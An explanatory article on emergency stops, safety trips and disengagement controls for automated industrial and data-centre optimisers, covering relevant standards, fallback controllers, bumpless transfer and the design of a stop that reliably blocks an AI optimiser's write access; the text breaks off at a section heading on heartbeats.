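# Emergency stop controls for automated industrial optimisers, and how operators should be trained to use them

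## What an industrial optimiser does, and three ways of stopping it

An industrial optimiser is software that repeatedly chooses the settings of a plant to improve some measure, usually energy use or output, and applies them without a person approving each change. The plant may be a refinery unit, a chemical column or a data centre's cooling system. The optimiser works on top of the plant's ordinary automation, adjusting the values that the automation then holds.

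Because the optimiser sits above the plant's basic controls, an operator can switch it off and leave the plant running. Industry also has two older kinds of stop, the red emergency-stop button and the automatic safety shutdown, and confusing the three does harm. An operator who presses the red button to get rid of a misbehaving optimiser may halt a plant that was otherwise running safely. If a colleague's sleeve is caught in a machine, switching off the optimiser will not stop the machine.

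### The layers of plant control

The bottom layer consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure, level or flow, and the valves, pumps and heaters that change them. Every layer above depends on these sensors for all its information about the plant. In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, Neve describes the Texas City refinery explosion of March 2005, in which a distillation tower overfilled with hydrocarbons and 15 workers died. He argues that a model comparing the level readings with a running balance of the tower's contents could have caught the discrepancy. He makes this argument in hindsight and reports no test of it, but his premise that a wrong reading gives a wrong setting applies to any optimiser.

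Next comes the basic control layer, the conventional controllers that keep working when the optimiser is off. Each holds one quantity at a setpoint, the value it has orders to maintain. Most are PID controllers (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative), which position a valve according to how far the measurement is from the setpoint, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. With e for the gap and u for the controller's output:

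u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·(de/dt)

An engineer tunes the three K constants for the loop. A flow controller with a setpoint of 40 cubic metres an hour opens its valve a little when the reading is 38 and closes it a little when the reading is 42. It typically repeats the calculation at least once a second. The formula does not test whether 40 is a sensible setpoint.

The optimiser supplies that number. It may find that 43 would give more product for the same energy and write 43 into the flow controller, which then adjusts the valve. Some optimisers write valve positions directly, and these are harder to switch off because no lower controller is already holding the quantity when the optimiser stops.

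The safety system runs alongside these layers, not on top of them. It has its own sensors and logic, and usually its own valves. It may do nothing visible for years, but when a measurement crosses a preset limit, it forces the equipment into a safe state, whatever the other layers are doing.

A learned program belongs in the optimiser's layer, with conventional control beneath it and an independent safety system alongside. Neve argues for keeping modern AI out of the bottom layer and the safety system because shutdowns, interlocks (automatic rules that block an action until some condition holds) and PID loops must be deterministic, while AI predicts the most likely outcome from its training data. Engineers can, however, freeze a trained program so that the same readings always produce the same setting. The stronger reason is that they can seldom check beforehand what it will do across every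 combination of readings, whereas they can do that for a trip that closes a valve above 180 °C.

### The main kinds of optimiser

Model predictive control uses a model of how the process responds over time. Every minute or so, it calculates the series of moves that should bring the plant closest to its targets without crossing a limit. It makes only the first move, then recalculates from new measurements.

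Real-time optimisation is slower. Every few hours, once the plant has settled, it uses an economic model to find the most profitable steady operating point, which it sends to the control layer below as targets.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, often in a simulator, which settings score highest on a measure its designers wrote. The result is a rule that turns readings into settings, and engineers often cannot tell from the rule why it gives a particular setting.

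Plants can stack these optimisers. Real-time optimisation commonly sits above predictive control, and Neve expects AI to suggest adjustments to predictive controllers as feed quality or prices change. He expects process plants to adopt it slowly, partly because many control systems have no outside network connection and should not have one. When optimisers are stacked, "optimiser off" can describe more than one state. An operator who switches off only the real-time optimisation leaves the predictive controller driving the plant towards the last targets it received.

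### Emergency stop, safety trip and disengagement

An emergency stop is a manually operated function that stops hazardous machine motion or energy and overrides all other functions. A safety trip is an automatic shutdown by the separate safety system when a measured value crosses a limit. Disengagement removes the optimiser's power to change the plant while the plant keeps running. (Machinery standards use "disengagement" for something else, the unlatching of an emergency-stop button after use.)

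| | Emergency stop | Safety trip | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it halts | Hazardous motion or energy in a machine, or in a defined section of it | The unit, or the part of it that the limit protects | Only the optimiser's changes to the plant |
| What triggers it | A person, with a single action | A measurement crossing a preset limit | An operator, or automatic logic when the heartbeat (the regular signal between optimiser and plant) fails |
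| What keeps running | Brakes, clamps, fire suppression and other protection | Whatever the safe state needs, such as cooling or venting | The whole plant, under the basic control layer or another fallback |
| What restarting costs | Inspection, a manual reset and a separate start command; possibly spoiled work | Finding the cause, then a full start-up, which can take hours or days in a continuous plant | Lost savings in the meantime, and a check before the optimiser returns |

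The consequences in the bottom row strongly affect how operators behave. Disengaging an optimiser unnecessarily loses some energy savings, whereas shutting down a continuous unit unnecessarily may lose a day's production and leads to a start-up with its own dangers. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration warns in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that people in a hurry to resume work neglect shutdown or start-up steps and fail to notice where colleagues are standing. The warning is about robots, but people can make the same mistakes when they hurry to restart a furnace or a compressor.

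Many process plants have a shutdown button in the control room that has features of both an emergency stop and a safety trip. A person presses it, as with an emergency stop, but it connects to the safety system, which then closes valves and opens vents in a fixed order, as in a safety trip. It helps operators to know this sequence, which the button's colour doesn't indicate.

### What ISO 13850 requires of the button

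*Safety of machinery* (2015), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard numbered ISO 13850, sets the design rules for the red button. Companies must follow ISO standards only where a law or contract requires it.

The emergency stop must be available and working at all times, in every operating mode, and a single human action must be enough to trigger it. It overrides every other function of the machine, but it must not impair other protection, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. Once someone has pressed the button, the stop stays in force until someone deliberately resets it, and until then no start command has any effect on the stopped operations. Resetting must not restart the machine, but only allow it to be started separately.

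Jeremy Pollard's *How to design emergency stops for machine uptime and operator safety*, in Control Design, describes an accident that shows why that last rule exists. A contractor had programmed an underground drilling machine with a latched output for its large hydraulic motor, so the "on" command stayed in memory while the power was off. The emergency stop worked, but when the crew recovered from it, the stored command started the motor although nobody had given a new one. A hydraulic hose flexed and injured the operator, who was standing in an area that should be empty while the pump is running.

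ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, which must not replace guards or other safety functions. This is because a button helps only after somebody notices the danger and reaches the button, and a hand can be in the rollers before then.

ISO 13850 also requires the stop to be designed so that the person deciding whether to press it does not have to consider the effects. The designer must therefore make sure in advance that stopping creates no additional hazard and needs no further intervention. ISO mentions a suitable rate of deceleration and a predetermined shutdown sequence as ways to do this. The standard is about machinery and sets no rules for disengaging an optimiser, but a disengagement control would be much less useful without the same property, because the operator would lose time working out whether the plant would cope.

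By default, an emergency stop button should stop the whole machine. ISO allows a smaller span of control where stopping all the linked machinery could create additional hazards or "unnecessarily affect production", provided that people can tell which button covers which section. Engineers may therefore consider production when they divide a line into sections, but operators should not consider it when deciding whether to press the button.

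The 2015 text is the third edition and is still the published version. ISO began a routine periodic review of it on 15 October 2025, but the review does not by itself change any requirement.

### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

ISO 13850 leaves the electrical side to a companion standard, IEC 60204-1, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. There IEC (2016) sorts stops by what happens to the power that drives the machine's actuators, the motors and cylinders that produce motion:

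- **Category 0** removes that power immediately. The machine comes to rest uncontrolled.
- **Category 1** keeps the power on while the machine slows under control, then removes it once the machine has stopped.
- **Category 2** also makes a controlled stop but leaves the power on afterwards.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the designer chooses between them based on a risk assessment of the particular machine. IEC allows one exception, for cases where removing power would create additional risk even after the machine has stopped. The designer may then leave the power on, as in category 2, as long as the control system monitors the standstill and safely removes power if the standstill fails.

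IEC allows "removing power" to mean removing only the power that generates torque or force, for example by declutching or by electronic means, so the control computer and its displays can stay on. Cutting the electrical supply is a separate function, called emergency switching off, intended for dangers such as electric shock.

None of the categories describes disengagement, after which the plant keeps pumping, heating and reacting. Even a category 2 stop, which looks closest because everything stays energised, brings the machine to a standstill.

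The current edition is IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), part 1, sixth edition, as amended in 2021. IEC (2026) still included that version in the set of 60204 standards it issued in July, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the German edition published in June, is based on the same amended text. IEC is preparing a seventh edition and in February 2026 approved a committee draft for registration as a draft standard. A plant specifying new equipment now should work to the amended sixth edition and check that it is still current before the equipment arrives.

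### Why IEC 61511 keeps the safety system apart

Refineries and chemical plants use a different standard, IEC 61511, for safety trips. It covers safety instrumented systems, the sensors, logic and valves that carry out a trip. It requires engineers to keep the ordinary control system separate from the safety system and independent of it, as far as the trip's reliability depends on that, unless they build the control system to the same safety requirements.

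Failures of ordinary control are a common cause of the emergencies that trips are meant to stop. Suppose one level sensor serves both the controller that fills a tank and the trip that prevents overfilling. If the sensor sticks at 60 per cent, the controller keeps filling the tank and the trip does not activate, because both rely on the same false reading.

In an invented example, control failures would overfill the tank once in ten years without the trip, and the trip fails on one demand in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the tank overflows once in a thousand years. But suppose 5 per cent of the control failures also disable the trip, because the systems share a part. The trip then fails on 5 per cent of occasions plus 1 per cent of the remaining 95 per cent, or about 6 per cent in all, and the tank overflows about once in 170 years. The plant has lost more than four-fifths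 of the protection that independent systems would give, although the trip is as well made as before.

Separation requires duplicate sensors, which must be bought, tested and repaired, and every extra instrument can shut the plant down by mistake. But an optimiser strengthens the case for separation, because it often saves money by running the plant closer to its limits, which leaves less margin when a fault occurs. The optimiser should therefore have no means of altering a trip limit or bypassing a trip. Disengaging it should leave every trip armed, because the operator may need them within minutes.

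### Three hard cases

The distinctions are usually easy to apply. They are harder to apply where cutting power is dangerous, or where switching off the optimiser changes nothing.

**A robot cell where cutting power can drop the load.** A robot is holding a 50-kilogram casting when a worker steps underneath. If a category 0 stop removes power from both the arm and the gripper, the casting may fall on the worker. OSHA lists a similar hazard, in which a hydraulic line leaks or bursts and the loss of pressure can let the arm drop onto a worker. It also notes that electrically powered robots stop faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones, and that springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can still hold dangerous energy.

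The emergency stop is still the right tool here, but it needs a better design. ISO notes that auxiliary equipment such as magnetic chucks, which grip a workpiece, and braking devices may have to keep working. A category 1 stop can slow the arm before its brakes take over, while the gripper keeps its own power supply. If the brakes cannot hold the weight, the exception for a monitored standstill with power on becomes relevant. *Stop Categories*, a table from the robot maker Universal Robots, describes this kind of stop as category 2, in which the arm stays on its planned path as it comes to rest and drive power remains on afterwards. Disengaging the optimiser would not help the worker, because if it sets the speed of the cell, switching it off leaves the arm moving at the last speed it set.

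Stopping the cooling pumps is dangerous in a reactor running an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. As a rule of thumb, the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. Cooling grows much more slowly, in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. For example, suppose a reactor at 80 °C releases 100 kilowatts, and coolant at 30 °C carries exactly that amount away. At 90 °C the reaction releases about 200 kilowatts, but the same coolant flow removes only 120. The gap widens with every further degree, which is how a runaway reaction begins. If the pumps stop, the cooling immediately falls towards zero.

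A button that cut power to everything in the building would therefore start the accident. It would also fail ISO's own test because it creates an additional hazard, and ISO 13850 exempts machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. IEC's rules on overheating motors address a similar problem. Protection normally switches the motor off, but where automatic interruption is unacceptable, as with fire pumps, it gives a warning so that the operator can respond. By the same reasoning, a reactor's cooling pumps should keep running even if a motor burns out.

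Once its temperature is running away, the reactor needs a safety trip that closes the feed valves and drives the cooling to full flow. In a batch reactor, where the ingredients are already inside, closing the feed may not be enough, and the trip may also have to inject a substance that stops the reaction. Disengaging the optimiser is useful only earlier, before the temperature runs away. For example, if the optimiser has been allowing warmer coolant to save energy and the temperature has begun to drift, switching it off and restoring the colder setting has little downside.

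An individual pump may still need an emergency stop, because a person can get caught in its coupling. The stop should shut down only that pump, and a standby pump elsewhere should take over the cooling.

Disengaging an optimiser can leave its last bad setpoint in force. Suppose a tank receives and discharges 30 cubic metres an hour, and a faulty reading causes the optimiser to raise the inflow setpoint to 40. An operator notices the level climbing, disengages the optimiser and sees the word OFF on the screen. The disengagement has succeeded by definition, because the optimiser can no longer change anything. But the flow controller still holds the inflow at 40, as designed, so the tank gains 10 cubic metres an hour. If it had room for 20 when the operator disengaged the optimiser, it will be full two hours later.

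As with the drilling machine, the fault is that a command stays in effect after whatever issued it has stopped. This is harder to notice in a process plant, because a latched motor visibly restarts as soon as the power returns, while a bad setpoint may take hours to have a visible effect, and by then another shift may be at the desk. The emergency stop does not solve the problem, since no machine is moving dangerously. The high-level trip should prevent the overflow, but it is the plant's last line of defence, and someone could have avoided relying on it by retyping the setpoint.

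Restoring the previous setpoint may not fix the problem either. If an optimiser reached 40 through fifty small changes, the previous value might be 39.8. The plant's fallback design should specify what replaces a bad setpoint before anyone presses the control. If it doesn't, the operator who disengages the optimiser must also go through the setpoints it left behind and correct them by hand.

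## What takes over when the optimiser is switched off

The fallback is whatever runs the plant after an operator disengages the optimiser. In the tank example, it was a flow controller holding a wrong number. If the fallback has been neglected, disengaging the optimiser can cause an accident even when stopping it was a sensible decision.

On 23 August 2019, Amazon Web Services (AWS) lost the system that controls and optimises cooling in part of its Tokyo operation. The system was moving from one host computer to another when a bug in a supplier's code caused it to exchange too many messages with the equipment, and it stopped responding. Engineers had designed the cooling to go to maximum until the control system came back, but in one data centre, according to the technology news site The Stack, it shut down instead. AWS reported, in a summary quoted by Computer Business Review, that staff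 had "minimum visibility" into the cooling and had to inspect and reset the equipment by hand. They found that some of the small industrial computers driving the air-handling units had frozen too. Servers overheated, and AWS had to scrap some of the hardware.

The Tokyo system was conventional automation, and it failed without anybody switching it off. The case still applies to optimisers because the cooling lost its supervisory control and did not enter the state engineers had chosen for that situation.

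### Four fallbacks and how they fail

**Holding the last setpoints** takes no design work, so a plant usually gets this fallback if nobody chooses another. It causes no sudden change, and it is usually right for a short gap because an optimiser that acts every five minutes can miss one adjustment with little effect. It fails when the settings were already wrong, as in the tank, or when conditions change. If an optimiser sets a building's cooling for a mild night and loses its connection at 3 a.m., the plant will still be running on the night settings at noon, when the offices are full and the sun is on the roof. Holding therefore needs a time limit, after which another fallback takes over.

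**Preset safe values** work if one set of values is safe in every operating condition. Maximum cooling is nearly always safe for a server hall, since overcooling mostly wastes electricity. A distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, has no setting that is always safe. Too little steam leaves the product impure, and too much can stop the liquid from flowing down the column.

The preset must also reach the equipment. In Tokyo the bug froze local controllers as well as the central system, which may be why maximum cooling never came on. Engineers can store the preset in the device that drives each fan or valve, so that the device applies it when the controller's signal stops. If that device might also freeze, a spring can push the valve to its safe position.

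**Conventional rules** respond to changing conditions, unlike fixed values, and are the usual choice where a plant already has them. But rules go out of date, and if they read the same level gauge as the optimiser, a gauge stuck at 60 per cent gives both the wrong level.

**Manual operation** lets people use judgement that fixed rules lack, but it needs enough people who can get to the equipment in time. In 2023 a voltage dip stopped all five chillers that were cooling water for two halls of a Microsoft data centre in Sydney. Only one of the two standby chillers worked, and staff followed the documented emergency procedure without success, according to iTnews' *Microsoft had three staff at Australian data centre campus*. The night team had as few as three people, too few to restart the chillers in time, and DatacenterDynamics reports that Microsoft temporarily increased it to seven.

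In a hypothetical case where 20 machines each need six minutes of one person's attention, three people would take 42 minutes and seven would take 18. If the hall overheats after half an hour, only the larger team would finish in time to save the servers.

A larger team can't help if it can't get into the affected area. When air handlers failed at an AWS data centre in Frankfurt, operators would normally have restored the cooling before customers noticed, but a fire suppression system had gone off in that section and kept them out, DatacenterDynamics reported. Staff also need to act in time. After a power failure at a site in the eastern United States, AWS promised more round-the-clock engineers so that they could switch to the generator by hand before the batteries ran down. Any plant that relies on people to step in has a similar deadline, and its operators should know how long it is.

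Although none of these events began with an operator disengaging an optimiser, they are relevant because people had to do similar work, taking over by hand and at short notice what automation had been doing.

### Google's data-centre cooling in 2018

Google's 2018 cooling system is a well-known early example of a learned optimiser with conventional rules as a backup. Since 2016 the company had used a program that only recommended settings. Operators found that applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort and asked whether they could get similar savings without it. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the 2018 system, which applied its settings directly.

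Every five minutes, the cloud-based program took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use. From the combinations that met its safety constraints, the program chose the one with the lowest predicted use. It sent those actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against a separate set of constraints before applying them.

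Google listed eight safety mechanisms. Two of them screen actions before they reach the plant: the program discards any action it has low confidence in, and the cloud and local systems each verify what is left. Continuous monitoring looks for broken constraints, and constant communication between cloud and plant would reveal a lost connection. The other four concern leaving AI control:

- If the AI breaks a safety constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state.
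- The transfer is smooth, to prevent sudden changes.
- On-site rules and heuristics serve as the backup.
- A human override is always available and supersedes any action by the AI.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the on-site rules would then control the plant. Gamble and Gao do not define the "neutral state" or report how often operators left AI control or how the plant behaved when they did. In their account, which is the company's own, cooling efficiency was 12 per cent better than the historical baseline at launch and around 30 per cent better nine months later, although Google had deliberately set narrow operating limits, giving up some savings for safety.

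### The Trane trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives much more detail about a similar program, BCOOLER. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with Google and Trane, a supplier of building-management systems, to test it for three months at each of two sites. One was a university plant that cooled several buildings, and the other was a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling used about 9 per cent less energy under BCOOLER than under Trane's rules at one site, and about 13 per cent less at the other.

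Trane's rules, which choose the machines to run and their setpoints, had control by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the building system acted on them only after its operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The developers and Trane could also each disable BCOOLER by hand if its recommendations made them uncomfortable, and Trane then had to flip the switch again before it could resume. BCOOLER was therefore easier to stop than to restart, which is sensible when an unnecessary stop only wastes some energy.

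To choose an action, BCOOLER first generated up to 100,000 candidates, all within fixed limits on the settings. For each one, ten separately trained neural networks predicted the energy use and the relevant sensor readings over the next 15 minutes. The program treated disagreement among the networks as a measure of doubt. For an upper limit u on a reading, it kept a candidate only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

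Here μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their spread, and α, the weight given to the spread, was 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the water must stay at or below 8.0 °C. A candidate with an average prediction of 7.6 °C and a spread of 0.3 °C passes, because the sum is 7.9 °C. If the spread is 0.5 °C, the sum is 8.1 °C and the candidate fails.

If no candidate action met the constraints, BCOOLER gave control back to the rules. When engineers investigated such cases, they found constraints that contradicted one another, so an empty list did not necessarily mean that the plant was in danger. There were 59 constraints on the settings and 24 on the sensor readings, and the facility managers had never before had to express their requirements so rigorously. Returning to the rules was still right, because a program with no permitted action should not take one that breaks its constraints.

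This filter is only as good as the predictions, so the building system ran its own safety checks on every action and could change the action before passing it to the equipment. Luo and colleagues found that the rules kept within the sensor limits only about as often as BCOOLER did, and that some limits were too tight for both.

The fallback in these trials was probably in better condition than most. Trane's rules had been freshly tuned before the start, and they ran the plant every other day because the researchers alternated the two controllers to compare them fairly. The savings figures exclude the two hours after each handover, which the researchers discarded so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other. The trials show that a building can change controllers daily for months, but the published results do not show how smoothly each change went.

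### What plants have deployed since

Few deployments have been published so far. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, examined 28 studies of control methods and found that 18 used simulation alone, while five used physical hardware or a working facility. They classified the studies from the abstracts, and no second person checked the classifications, so the counts are approximate. Companies may also run systems they never write about.

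*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests candidate control programs on a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live data, and includes verification by experts. The paper reports savings of up to 4.09 per cent over conventional control in case studies on a real data-centre cooling system. Advance testing should make bad settings rarer, but they can still pass the tests if the twin no longer matches the plant, so the plant still needs a fallback.

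Many newer data centres cool their servers with liquid, and the fallback rules for these systems may be weak. In *LC-Opt*, Naug, Guillen and colleagues (2025) built a research test environment from a digital twin of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling system. They observe that liquid cooling still relies largely on fixed settings or simple rules, and they consider it impractical to write rules that adapt well to such complex systems. If so, a learned controller's fallback will be coarse, and the change at handover may be large.

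One Japanese chemical plant had no control rules to return to if its optimiser was switched off. Yokogawa (2022), a maker of industrial control systems, reports that its learning program ran a distillation column at a plant of the materials company JSR for 35 days without a break, setting the valves directly. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The companies chose it because neither PID nor predictive control had managed to automate it, so operators had worked the valves by hand, allowing for rain, snow and sudden changes in air temperature.

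The plant kept its existing interlocks and other safety functions. The companies say they planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, but their public account does not include the plan. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say they can stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. For these valves, normal operation meant an operator setting them by hand. The staff also say that the AI works both valves at the same time, which a person cannot do. In Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*, Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa says that the results of manual adjustment varied with the operator's expertise. Stopping the AI there probably means accepting poorer control, which can still be safe if the safety trips are armed and a capable operator is free.

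During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a member of the plant's staff several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Yokogawa says the AI needed basically no intervention, and it ran until the plant closed for maintenance. The trial therefore hardly tested the fallback that would take over if the AI were stopped.

PROCESS Worldwide reported that ENEOS Materials, which took over the business from JSR, formally adopted the program after almost a year of field testing. Yokogawa describes it as still in routine use. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) describes the program as working within the plant's main control system. When staff try a new version, they can go back to the current one. This protects against a bad update, but not against a failed sensor, which would give both versions wrong readings.

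### Bumpless transfer

Bumpless transfer is a change of controller without a sudden jump in setpoints or valve positions. For example, an optimiser might be holding a building's chilled water at 6.0 °C when an operator disengages it, while the fallback rule specifies 7.5 °C.

If the setpoint jumps from 6 °C to 7.5 °C, the water is 1.5 °C too cold, and the basic controller cuts the chiller back hard. The chiller may switch off for lack of load. If it does, the water warms past 7.5 °C during the minimum wait before the chiller can restart. If the fallback instead raises the setpoint by 0.1 °C a minute, the change takes 15 minutes, so the water stays close to the setpoint and the chiller has time to adjust.

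Ramping the setpoint is enough where a basic controller already holds the valve. A controller that takes over the valve from an optimiser needs one more step. The integral term of the PID formula accumulates past gaps, and in an idle controller it may have any value. At the moment of transfer, engineers have the controller reset this term so that its output matches the valve's present position. Leaving out the derivative term:

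integral term = present valve position − Kp·e

If the valve is 60 per cent open and Kp·e is 5 per cent, the integral term starts at 55 per cent, so the valve does not move. The controller then corrects the temperature gradually.

Machines that are either on or off cannot ramp. In the Trane trials, chillers were not supposed to switch on and off more than once every two hours. If an optimiser has just stopped a chiller that the rules would have left on, the rule-based controller must either wait to restart it or break the limit and wear the machine.

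When the optimiser's setting is itself the danger, a smooth handover prolongs it. Suppose a faulty optimiser has let the chilled water rise to 9.0 °C, the servers are getting hot, and the rule again specifies 7.5 °C. If the setpoint falls by 0.1 °C a minute, it stays too high for 15 minutes after the operator acts, and the total excess is ½ × 1.5 × 15, or about 11 degree-minutes. At 0.5 °C a minute, the ramp takes three minutes and the excess is about 2 degree-minutes. Changing the setpoint in one step avoids the excess, but it requires a burst of output from the chiller and may trip it, leaving the servers with no cooling.

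Designers can resolve much of this by treating the stop as two events. The optimiser immediately loses its power to change the plant, and the fallback then moves the setpoint at its own rate. That rate can differ by direction, so that the fallback cools the water quickly but warms it slowly. Engineers can find out beforehand how fast a chiller can change without tripping. Operators need to know that the setpoint changes gradually, or they may see the old temperature on the screen and conclude that the stop has failed. Gamble and Gao include smooth transfer and human override among Google's mechanisms, but do not say how long the transfer took.

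### How an unused fallback decays

The better an optimiser works, the less often the fallback runs, so faults in the fallback stay hidden until somebody needs it. Suppose some change, such as a renamed sensor or a replaced pump, breaks the fallback once in ten years on average. If engineers test it every year and repair what they find, it will be broken about 5 per cent of the time. Monthly tests bring that down to about 0.4 per cent. After five years without a test, the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent.

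Plants change faster than this example may suggest. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months or years as scale and dirt build up, then recover once someone cleans them. Temperature sensors drift, and their readings jump when a technician recalibrates them. The software that passed BCOOLER's actions to the equipment also changed several times during the trial. BCOOLER retrained every day on new data and could adapt to these changes, whereas conventional rules keep the same tuning until an engineer revises it.

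Sensor drift can also become hidden in the optimiser's settings. In one case, a chiller's own thermometer read about 1.1 °C higher than the one on the main supply pipe, where the limit was 7.2 °C. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 8.3 °C, because the supply then came out at 7.2 °C. If an operator disengaged the optimiser, the fallback held its last setpoints, and a technician then corrected the chiller's thermometer, the supply would rise to 8.3 °C, over the limit, although nobody had changed a setpoint. A rule that set the chiller to 7.2 °C would have avoided this, but it would have made the water colder than necessary before the correction.

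An optimiser may also move the plant into conditions that the old rules never handled. One of Google's operators told Gamble and Gao he was amazed that the AI had learned to use winter weather to produce colder than normal water. BCOOLER sometimes ran the water between the chillers and the cooling towers colder than Trane's rules did. Engineers may never have tested the old rules from such a starting point, though neither change is dangerous in itself.

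The problem is worse if the owner comes to depend on the optimiser's efficiency. In another invented example, a data centre's rule-based controls can cool 10 megawatts of servers. The optimiser gets more cooling from the same equipment, so the owner installs another 1.5 megawatts of servers. The rule-based controls can't cool them all, so an operator who disengages the optimiser must also shut down servers. In hot weather or under heavy load, the optimiser may not be able to cool them all either. Luo and colleagues found that BCOOLER's advantage was smaller in those conditions, when the equipment was near its maximum capacity and there was less room to optimise.

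Regular use is the most direct way to keep a fallback working. For a plant that saves 13 per cent with the optimiser, running on the fallback rules one day a month would reduce that saving by about 0.4 of a percentage point. Some of those days should be hot and busy, because mild weather is an easy test. Where the fallback is a person, as with the butadiene column, operators also need regular practice because manual skill fades.

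Between these days, engineers can calculate what the rules would do, without applying them, and compare the result with the optimiser's choices. Luo and colleagues did this regularly to check BCOOLER and to find constraints that were too tight. A plant could use the same comparison to maintain its fallback. If the two diverged further, engineers would know to revise the rules or plan for a longer ramp.

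## How to build a control that stops the optimiser at once

Even a fallback in good condition can't control the plant while the optimiser keeps overwriting the fallback's settings, so the disengagement control must remove the optimiser's write access to the plant and then start the fallback. Because ISO 13850 sets no rules for such a control, engineers have to base its design on features that plant controllers already have and on failures of other automation.

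Suppose a building's chilled-water optimiser runs in a supplier's cloud service and sends new setpoints every five minutes. The setpoints reach the plant controller through a gateway, a small computer at the edge of the site's network. At 14:02 an operator sees the water getting too warm and presses the stop button.

### Blocking the optimiser at the plant

The button's signal must first reach the plant controller. If a wire breaks or a contact sticks, nobody will notice until somebody needs the button. Emergency stops typically have redundant contacts, and safety systems can check them continuously with test pulses, as Pollard explains in Control Design. A disengagement button can use the same parts. If current normally flows through the circuit and a press interrupts it, a broken wire will also stop the optimiser. This unnecessary stop wastes some energy but reveals the fault.

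Pressing the stop button a second time should do nothing. If the same button also restarts the optimiser, then when two operators react to the same alarm, the second may restart what the first has just stopped.

The controller then stops accepting the optimiser's setpoints. Many controllers can already do this because each control block, the software that runs one loop or device, has a mode that determines whose setpoint it uses. According to the user-forum answer *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, one type of block in Emerson's DeltaV control system follows supervisory control in cascade mode and the operator in automatic mode. The operator's switch in the Trane trials did the same thing.

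The supplier's dashboard may also have an off switch, but a stop inside the optimiser works only if the program can still respond, and the operator may be pressing the button because the program is not responding. A stop sent to a cloud service also needs a working connection. The Tokyo cooling failure began during a move between host computers, so a stop sent to the old host might never have reached the new one. Some cloud services restart failed programs automatically, so a new copy of the optimiser could start just after an operator stops the old one.

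A block at the plant works in all these cases, and also if an intruder has taken over the cloud service, because the controller ignores whatever the optimiser sends. The block is also simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly.

The block can still fail if setpoints can reach the equipment by another route. For example, an optimiser might send most setpoints through the gateway but reach one older chiller through the manufacturer's remote-access link. Closing the gateway would leave that chiller under the optimiser's control. Engineers should put the block as close to the equipment as possible, where all the routes have joined. They should also list every value the optimiser can write, so that they can test the block on each one.

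### Cancelling queued commands

Suppose the optimiser sent a setpoint at 14:01:50, and the message is still waiting in the gateway when the operator presses the button at 14:02:00. The controller will reject the message if it arrives while the optimiser is stopped. But if a colleague re-engages the optimiser at 14:04 and the message arrives ten seconds later, the controller will apply a setting calculated before the stop.

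A session number prevents messages sent before a stop from taking effect after the optimiser is re-engaged. The controller issues a new number each time someone engages the optimiser, say 41 before the stop and 42 after it, and then rejects any message marked 41. A five-minute expiry time would still let an old message through if someone re-engaged the optimiser within those five minutes. Expiry times are still useful for messages delayed within a session, provided the clocks at both ends agree.

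The controller may also have unfinished commands, such as a setpoint change scheduled for 15:00 or a slow ramp from 6 °C to 9 °C. The stop must cancel these, or the setpoint will still change after the operator thinks the optimiser is off.

If a chiller received its start command 20 seconds before the operator pressed stop, interrupting the startup may be harder on the machine than letting it finish. Engineers should decide in advance, for each machine, whether the stop control interrupts a startup, and design the fallback to take over from the resulting state.

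### Starting the fallback and confirming the stop

The fallback starts next, with a bumpless transfer where the design includes one. If the fallback starts before the block takes effect, both it and the optimiser may write to the same setpoint, and the later write will replace the earlier one. The fallback must also be able to start without a message from the optimiser, which may be unable to send one.

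The operator then needs to know that the stop has worked. NI's *foundation fieldbus operational modes*, a support page about a digital network for plant instruments, distinguishes a block's target mode from its actual mode. The two can differ, for example when part of the device is offline. If the display changes to OFF as soon as the target changes, the operator may walk away while the optimiser is still writing. The display should therefore show OFF only once the actual mode has changed. If that has not happened within, say, two seconds, it should show that the stop has failed and direct the operator to a backup, such as a switch that disconnects the gateway.

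A controller can also change mode without anybody noticing. John Rezabek describes a near miss during a plant start-up in Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024). When a fired heater's temperature reading went above the top of its scale, the controller switched to manual by default and held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode during the busy start-up, and the heater nearly burned.

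Rezabek explains that replacing an old instrument can introduce this behaviour. Newer devices may flag a reading beyond the configured scale as uncertain even when it is accurate, and the control block then drops to manual unless someone has changed a default option. An optimiser's operators could be surprised in the same way, so the confirmation should show which controller has taken over and what it is doing, for example: "Rules in control since 14:02. Chilled water moving from 9.0 to 7.5 °C."

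Finally, the controller should log the time of the press, the panel used, the last setpoint accepted, the settings in force and any later attempts by the optimiser to write. The log should be stored at the plant, because a cloud log may have a gap if the connection failed. The operator can add the reason for the stop afterwards, since entering it first would delay the stop and the operator may not know it yet.

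### The heartbeat and its time-out

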